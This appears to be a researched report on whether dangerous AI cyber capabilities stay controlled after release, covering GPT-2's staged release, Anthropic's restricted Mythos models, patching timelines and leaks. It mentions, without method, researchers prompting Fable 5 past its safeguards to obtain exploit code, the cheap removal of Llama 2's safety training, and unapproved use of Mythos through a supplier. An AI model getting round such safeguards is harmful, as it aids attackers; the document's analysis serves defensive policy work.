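# Whether dangerous AI capabilities can be kept under control after release, and whether limited computing capacity explains limited access

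## What a developer controls once a model is released

Companies that build large AI models decide who may use each one and on what terms. Most models are available to anyone who pays or registers. Some developers now limit their most capable models to approved users because, they say, these models could do serious harm if misused. Anthropic, a US developer, did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a selected group of firms received it before other firms and researchers had anything comparable. Whether such a restriction can last depends partly on what the developer still controls once outsiders begin to use the model, which varies with how the model is released.

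A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them, and OpenAI set their values by having the model predict the next word across the text of 8 million web pages. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. It happens every time someone puts a question to the model, and anyone with the weights, some software and enough hardware can do it without the developer's consent. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a weights file is both information, which anyone who holds it can copy and pass on, and a tool, which does practical work on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information by keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests over the internet.

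Under internal use, only the developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, can run the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that these evaluators can often only send queries and read the outputs, and have days rather than weeks to do it. Restricted access opens the hosted model to organisations or people whom the developer has approved. General release opens it to any paying or registered user, but the developer keeps the weights. Open-weight release lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this range as a continuum, and actual releases fall at many points along it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become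 public, because nobody can reverse that step.

### Four powers

"Control" over a model covers four powers: choosing who uses it, watching what they do with it, changing its safeguards (the measures that refuse, block, redirect or monitor dangerous requests), and withdrawing it. A developer that hosts the model can have all four, because every request passes through the developer's machines. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through a web interface and a programming interface. OpenAI approved the users, sorted proposed uses into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and monitored what people sent. It could also change the rules or cut off anyone who broke them. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses all four powers over that copy (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*).

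| Form of release | Choose the users | Watch their use | Change the safeguards | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes: staff and invited testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access | Yes, by name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General release | Only by refusing or closing accounts | Yes, over many more users | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | No | No | Only in later versions; anyone can strip the existing ones | No |

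A "yes" in the table means that the developer holds the power, but it may not work. Users of a hosted model can disguise a harmful request, and withdrawal stops only future use, so users keep whatever they have already obtained from the model. Toh and Jain also cite work in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own customisation service. In such a case, the provider can at least detect the attempt and close the account.

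A developer that releases a model's weights cannot cut off a user by closing an account, and removing the safeguards costs little. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A safety test done before release therefore gives little information about the altered versions that other people make and share.

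### A model and a capability

All four powers apply to one particular set of weights. A capability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a web browser, is not tied to those weights, and other people may acquire it in other ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists six routes: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), access bought through intermediaries, and the release of a comparable model by a competitor or a foreign developer. Only some of these routes involve the guarded model. Independent development also gets easier with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, so a capability that only the largest investor could afford at first comes within reach of an actor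 with a moderate budget.

Commey models how long each group of people must wait, under a restriction, for an adequate substitute for the withheld model. If substitutes arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of their rates. Releasing the withheld model immediately would then raise a group's expected capability at year *t* by only *q* × e^(−λt), where *q* is how useful the model is to them. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the scattered, often poorly funded defenders of ordinary software, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At those rates, the chance of still having no substitute after one year is 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender. After three years, the chances are 6%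 and 12%.

The rates are assumptions, and Commey keeps them separate from the evidence from real releases. The argument depends only on how the rates rank. A restriction delays access temporarily and most affects whoever has the fewest alternatives. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction holds defenders back for longer. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to steal or build anything, have a λ close to zero, so a restriction denies them nearly the whole benefit while it lasts. Published weights also cannot be recalled.

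A developer can keep full control of its model and still lose control over who has the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer vets every user, catches every misuse, and never has its weights stolen. Then another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The first developer still holds all four powers over its own model, but anyone who can run the other model now has the same capabilities. Commey's formula understates how abrupt this change is, because he assumes that each group finds a substitute independently and leaves out shocks that reach everyone on the same day. After such a release, restricting the first model mostly inconveniences people who would have used it properly.

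Restricting a model could still have some value after a rival open-weight model is published, for two reasons. The open-weight model may not match the restricted one at the dangerous task itself. Commey points out that a substitute may be good enough to discover vulnerabilities but still fail to carry out an intrusion unaided. The people who obtain the open-weight model may also lack the hardware or skill to run it. Whether any open-weight model of 2026 matches Claude Mythos Preview in this way has to be measured, and the answer doesn't depend on how careful Anthropic is.

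### GPT-2, 2019

Developers encountered the difference between controlling a model and controlling a capability early, with a model that is weak by present standards. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the training data, the training code and the large model's weights. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work, but said it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

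The February post promised further public discussion in six months but did not promise any later releases. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May with the second model, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the model sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's earlier posts label the two smallest 117 and 345 million.) The stages differed in model size, and each model was available to everyone. In the staged access of 2026, the model stays the same and more users get access at each stage.

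Between stages, four research institutions studied the larger versions. Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement that barred them from passing it on, required an update every four weeks and gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript before submission. Because these partners had the weights on their own computers, OpenAI had to rely on the contract for control it would otherwise have had by hosting the model.

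Outsiders tried to replicate GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His *Addendum* reports that the replication fell short, though accounts of the episode often call it a success. On a standard test of word prediction, where lower is better, his model scored 109 and OpenAI's scored 8.6, and he doubted that his was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had made a full-size version public.

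Before OpenAI reached the last stage of its GPT-2 release, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, using an estimated $50,000 of cloud computing, and published the weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that it came close to the original on most of the tests they ran. They argued that others could easily do the same and that such models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text.

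OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). Other developers had already released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Before OpenAI's release schedule of about nine months had ended, two students reproduced the capability it was restricting. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but its paper described the method and its small release included the software for encoding text. The students adapted most of their code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The cost of imitation has kept falling since. Willison (2024) reported that anyone with a server of eight graphics processors could retrain the smallest GPT-2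 in 90 minutes for $20, though not the 1.5-billion-parameter version that OpenAI withheld.

GPT-2 provides almost no evidence about whether withholding a model prevents harm, because observers found little misuse before or after the full release. Solaiman and colleagues thought that staged release would mainly affect malicious actors of low and middling skill, and they admitted that they could not observe the most capable ones well. Commey later drew the same distinction between opportunists and actors with their own routes to the capability.

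### The early writing on release

Solaiman and colleagues wrote the first full insider account of a staged release. Before announcing GPT-2, they did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards they mostly could not find out how far replication attempts had got. Because the effect of one developer's decision often depends on what other developers decide, they recommended channels of communication between laboratories, shared methods for weighing risks, and standard arrangements for sharing models with outside researchers. They also noted that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users, so that auditors need not fear losing access if their findings are unflattering.

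Earlier discussion had asked which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane called this approach "selective disclosure" and counted GPT-2's release as an example. He thought it could not work well for software, because no choice of what to disclose lets users do only beneficial things. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that its makers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they feared offensive output. Users who found substitute code online had the complete system, and the rest could not run it at all. Structured access instead lets people use a model without direct access to its weights. It combines controls on use with controls on modification and reproduction, such as quotas that make it harder to copy a model by collecting its outputs.

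An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access, and that giving everyone an unrestricted copy lets people use the technology freely but gives them no say in its rules. A more important limit here is that structured access only governs people who use the model through its developer. It can't stop a laboratory from training a comparable model itself, which is roughly what the Brown students did.

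Shevlane also remarked that OpenAI had commercial as well as protective motives for hosting GPT-3. Hosting looks the same from the outside whatever the motive, and a developer without enough hardware to serve everyone would also have to limit access. The questions for Claude Mythos Preview and the models that have followed it are therefore how long a restriction on access lasts, what ends it, and whether safety was the reason for it.

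## Staged access and the argument for a defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave the model first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

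According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic limited the model's release because broad access could help attackers do the same. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore chose both the restriction and the condition for lifting it, which was to have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

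On 22 May Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeats that the company had not yet developed the safeguards it needed.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners sole access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The timing is hard to reconcile with the statement of 2 June, although Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch.

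After the split, anyone could use the model, but not for everything. The restriction on public use now depends on how well Fable 5's classifiers work. These are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, inspect requests and answers, and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic designed them to block exploit writing, break-ins, and searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to allow secure coding and the repair of known flaws. It also set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

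### The suspension in June

The first general release lasted three days. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

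Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It argued that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, nobody could release a new frontier model.

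The government's reasoning is harder to establish, and its link to the Amazon report rests mainly on Anthropic's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the order, and Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. When access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

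Mythos 5 also needed permission to return because the directive named it, even though the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding.

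Even then, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic had drawn up its list of users voluntarily in April, but by July the decision over who could be on it was partly the government's.

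Anthropic hosted both models, so it could withdraw them within about a day. But it could not withdraw them only from the foreign nationals the order targeted, so American defenders also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access, which includes the successor model Mythos 5.1.

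OpenAI also gave a new model a limited release on 26 June, the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US users. It later restricted access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, much as Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for vetted defenders.

### The argument in four premises

The case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders need a head start. It depends on four premises:

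1. The model gives attackers material help that they could not get from existing models.
2. Restricting access keeps the model from most attackers for a time.
3. Defenders use that time to find and fix flaws.
4. The time is long enough for the fixes to reach the computers that need them.

Most of the public dispute has been about whether the model helps attackers much. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* identifies the main point of contention among security experts as whether older models can do largely the same things. If they can, there is little to restrict. The argument's premises about time have had less attention, and the evidence for them is weaker.

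### How much the model helps an attacker

The best independent test from the month of the announcement is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

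With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and it also improved clearly. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than the institute did.

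The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders watching it and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it was inside. They could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

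In the same evaluation, the model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control network. The institute later found that the version supplied to Glasswing partners completed that simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, two skills that most coverage had treated as one. For exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Epoch found that some people had judged the two models equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview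 that was weaker than the one partners received, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Anthropic's own experiments also support this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison thought the caution was justified in this case, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to generate publicity.

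Epoch AI could not tell how much had changed in the discovery of flaws. At 21 large software organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. As Epoch AI notes, these figures count only published flaws, so they leave out much of what partners found. More importantly, the partners had received up to $100 million in credits to search with, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

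The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several other AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, of which only one turned out to be real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had. One unusually clean program can't settle the question, but the result suggests that much of the surge came from greater search effort rather than a more capable model.

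The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme a fantastic PR move and denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He may be close to right about finding flaws, but the benchmark results do not support extending his view to exploiting them, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of any model on sale in April.

Defenders mainly need to find their flaws, and public models could already help them find many, whereas attackers need a working exploit. If the restriction mostly withheld the ability to write exploits, it hindered attackers more than excluded defenders. Exploits also help defenders, however, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and saves time checking false reports.

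### How long the restriction could keep attackers out

Some people used Mythos without authorisation, but most attackers have to wait until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. A short estimate of that wait is 16 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.5. A long estimate is about 143 days, based on the plan to publish the weights of GLM-5.3.

Both figures assume that the new model is a good enough substitute. If Epoch's index is right, GPT-5.5 was not a full substitute for writing exploits. It was also a hosted model, so its developer could still monitor and block users. Sixteen days is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the defenders' head start. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or 239 to 421 days after the April announcement.

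### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing partners searched their own code quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The update does not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

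Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these it publishes counts at each stage. First, the model flags a possible flaw. Anthropic then either sends it to an outside security firm, which reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers, or reports it to them directly without that check. Most reports so far have gone directly to the maintainers. The maintainers then write a fix, which users have to install. Almost all the delay comes after the model has flagged the flaw.

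By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 97, or 6%. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves these figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reports that Anthropic rated as serious, or 14%. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

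The share of flaws fixed rose only modestly with more time. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws, 5,087 reported and 629 fixed, or 12% of the reports and under 2% of everything the models had flagged. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. The number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four more years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones.

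These counts overstate the problem in some respects. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Anthropic can also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. And many of the flaws may not be urgent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

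Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Nearly five months into the programme, the dashboard listed 421 fixes, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. Garrity did not conclude that the model is useless for finding flaws, and outside firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed by November to be real. But the discrepancy suggests that the number of fixes is approximate, perhaps to within a factor of two.

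Schneier had complained in May that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company responded to the general concern by citing the custom of keeping a flaw secret while maintainers work on it. In the meantime, it publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each finding so that outsiders can later check the details against its original claims. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but flaws are still being fixed slowly.

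### Whether the time was long enough

A head start protects a computer from a particular flaw only if defenders finish before attackers get a comparable model. In symbols:

*H* > *F* + *R* + *I*

Here *H* is the length of the head start in days, *F* is the day defenders find the flaw, *R* is the time they need to check, report and repair it, and *I* is the time users need to install the repair. The condition applies to each flaw separately, so the same head start can be long enough for a flaw found in the first week but too short for one found in the third month.

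Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to fix on average. At the slow end, finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. If a fix arrives sooner, the finder normally waits about 45 more days so that users can update. The following results assume that users take 45 days to install a fix.

| Head start | Repair takes 14 days | Repair takes 90 days |
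|---|---|---|
| 16 days | Too short by at least 43 days | Too short by at least 119 days |
| 143 days | Covers flaws found in the first 84 days | Covers flaws found in the first 8 days |

On these assumptions, a 16-day head start is too short for any flaw found after the announcement to be patched on users' systems in time. Even if users installed every fix at once, defenders would have only two days to find a flaw. With 143 days, the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast maintainers work. Defenders can search until the end of June if maintainers need two weeks, but only until mid-April if they need the full 90 days.

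Defenders started before the public announcement. Anthropic had been using an early version of the model internally since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, and some partners had been using it for several weeks by April. The best-known early find was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. It already had a fix on 25 March, as Willison confirmed from the project's public records. Counting from 24 February lengthens the shorter head start to 58 days. Even then, if a flaw were found on the first day, repaired in 14 days and the repair installed in another 45, the installation would come one day too late.

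The two-week average probably understates how long most flaws take to repair. It covers only repaired flaws, and by 22 May maintainers had repaired just 14% of the serious ones reported to them. Those still waiting will pull the average up. The totals support this, since the dashboard that Garrity examined showed 421 fixes at roughly the end of the 143 days, by which time Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings.

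Nobody has published a comparable figure for installation. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that "patched" means only that a fix exists, and that users may not have installed it. Many devices can still lack a fix after its release. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device remains vulnerable until someone updates it.

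Installing fixes late is also dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit writing in Fable 5. Once attackers have a model that writes exploits well, they can work through recent fixes and attack anyone who has not updated. A fix released shortly before the head start ends may do little to protect those users.

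A head start of a few months seems to have been enough for products whose makers control the whole process. Mozilla could search its own code, write the fix and send it to users without waiting for an outside volunteer. Business customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers working on their own code. Open-source software, on which much of the internet depends, did much worse. A head start that ends too soon still has some value, because every fix removes one opening for attackers, but most of the flaws found are still unfixed when it ends.

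More time would help only if defenders used it to fix flaws faster. At the pace of May to November, each extra month adds about 100 fixes and more than 600 new reports. Paying for more reviewers and maintainers might improve security as much as restricting access for longer. Anthropic has moved partly towards this view, and said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

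### Defenders outside the programme

Glasswing directly benefited only the organisations chosen as members. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) described the programme at its launch as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. Several of them sell security products or cloud services, so early access could help them against competitors as well as attackers. Hospitals, local governments and small software firms had to wait, although they often have the fewest other ways to find flaws in their systems. In Commey's model, a restriction delays such defenders the longest.

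Anthropic answers that it chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many are suppliers, so when they fix their products, customers who never use Mythos also become safer. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access through a separate scheme, and other organisations could use Anthropic's public models and some of the tools partners had developed.

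This is a good answer for widely shared software, because one repair to an operating system protects far more people than the same effort spent on a single hospital's network. But the hospital also has its own code, old equipment and badly configured machines, which a supplier cannot fix. Its staff must also install, without the model's help, the large number of new updates that Glasswing produces.

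Anthropic accepts that Glasswing is too small. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, less than 0.2% of that number. The application system introduced in October may reach many more, since defenders no longer have to wait for an invitation.

This reply is in some tension with the case for restriction. Anthropic reassures excluded defenders that public models already find large numbers of flaws. The more flaws public models can find, the less defenders lose by waiting, but the smaller the restricted model's advantage in finding them. The two positions are consistent only if Anthropic is mainly withholding the ability to write exploits and find the most difficult flaws. Its rules for Fable 5 restrict roughly those abilities. The original restriction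 withheld the whole model, so excluded defenders also lost its help with writing fixes and checking reports, the work that was delaying everyone.

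## Leaks of information, access and weights

Every estimate of the defenders' head start assumes that a restricted model stays with the users its developer approved. Leaks differ greatly in seriousness. In a knowledge leak, outsiders learn that a model exists, what it can do or how its developer built it. In an access leak, they use the model on systems the developer controls. In a weights leak, they get a copy of the weights and can run the model themselves.

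The developer's options after a leak also depend on what leaked. It cannot take back information, though most facts about a model do little harm on their own. It can end an access leak by closing the connection, but outsiders keep any exploit the model has already written for them. A weights leak is as irreversible as an open-weight release.

### What outsiders learned in March

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the magazine Fortune revealed that the model existed. Anthropic kept its website files in a system that made every upload public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Most looked like leftover images from old blog posts, but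 one was a draft announcement of a new model. Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune told it of the problem, and attributed the exposure to human error in setting up the system.

The draft named the model, described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and expensive to run, and set out a plan to give it to defenders first. A second article by Nolan, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was testing such a model with early customers.

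Nobody could use the leaked draft to attack a computer. Rival developers learned from it that a model larger than Anthropic's existing ones had become much better at exploiting software. This may have encouraged them to build their own, but Anthropic made the same information public on 7 April. The main effect of the leak was that Anthropic could not choose when the news came out.

Leaks of technical knowledge could matter more, since a leaked training method would help a rival reproduce a model. Within days of the first exposure, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The company told Fortune (2026) that this was a packaging mistake, again due to human error, and that no customer data or credentials were involved. The code did not contain the models that Claude Code is built around.

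Outsiders have also broken in deliberately. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI tools, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In October, the start-up Cathedral took less than 12 hours to reach salary data, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and did not reach its code or model weights.

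Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the October intrusion was, and both have an interest in the answer. Cathedral sells AI-based security, so an alarming report helps advertise its products. Anthropic says its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, but Cathedral still had time to read confidential material. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

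### Unapproved use of Mythos Preview

The first known access leak involving Mythos Preview began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly since the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is good evidence that its members could use the model.

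Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that supplier or affected its own core systems.

How the group used Mythos Preview is less certain. According to The Decoder, its members used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and avoided cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Both claims come from the group's side, and outsiders cannot check them without Anthropic's records of the group's requests.

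Anthropic described what was probably the same incident in an August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers, whose workers produce and grade training material, had used models outside their assigned work. The access route had been open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken weights or customer data. The month, the supplier connection and the two weeks of use fit Bloomberg's report.

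Anthropic responded quickly after an outsider alerted it, but its own monitoring had either missed about two weeks of use or failed to stop it. The people who got in had a more capable model than the public did, and it ran there without an important safeguard, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

### Copies of the weights

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing them directly with one another. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop.

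Meta had chosen the recipients, but it sent them the actual files, so access stayed restricted only as long as every recipient kept the files private. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had similarly leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

Glasswing members, by contrast, send requests to a hosted model. A careless or dishonest member can let somebody else use Mythos but has no weights to hand over. Anyone who wants the weights must break into the systems that store them or get help from someone with access to those systems.

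As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only modest reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep a theft quiet, and an owner who noticed one might also prefer not to announce it.

Some security professionals assume that a theft has already happened. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that if a random Discord forum could reach Mythos, China had already breached it. Lindner gave no direct evidence. A state agency may well have found a way to use the hosted model. But the forum got access through a supplier, which is little evidence about whether anyone could copy the weights,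 because Anthropic protects them separately.

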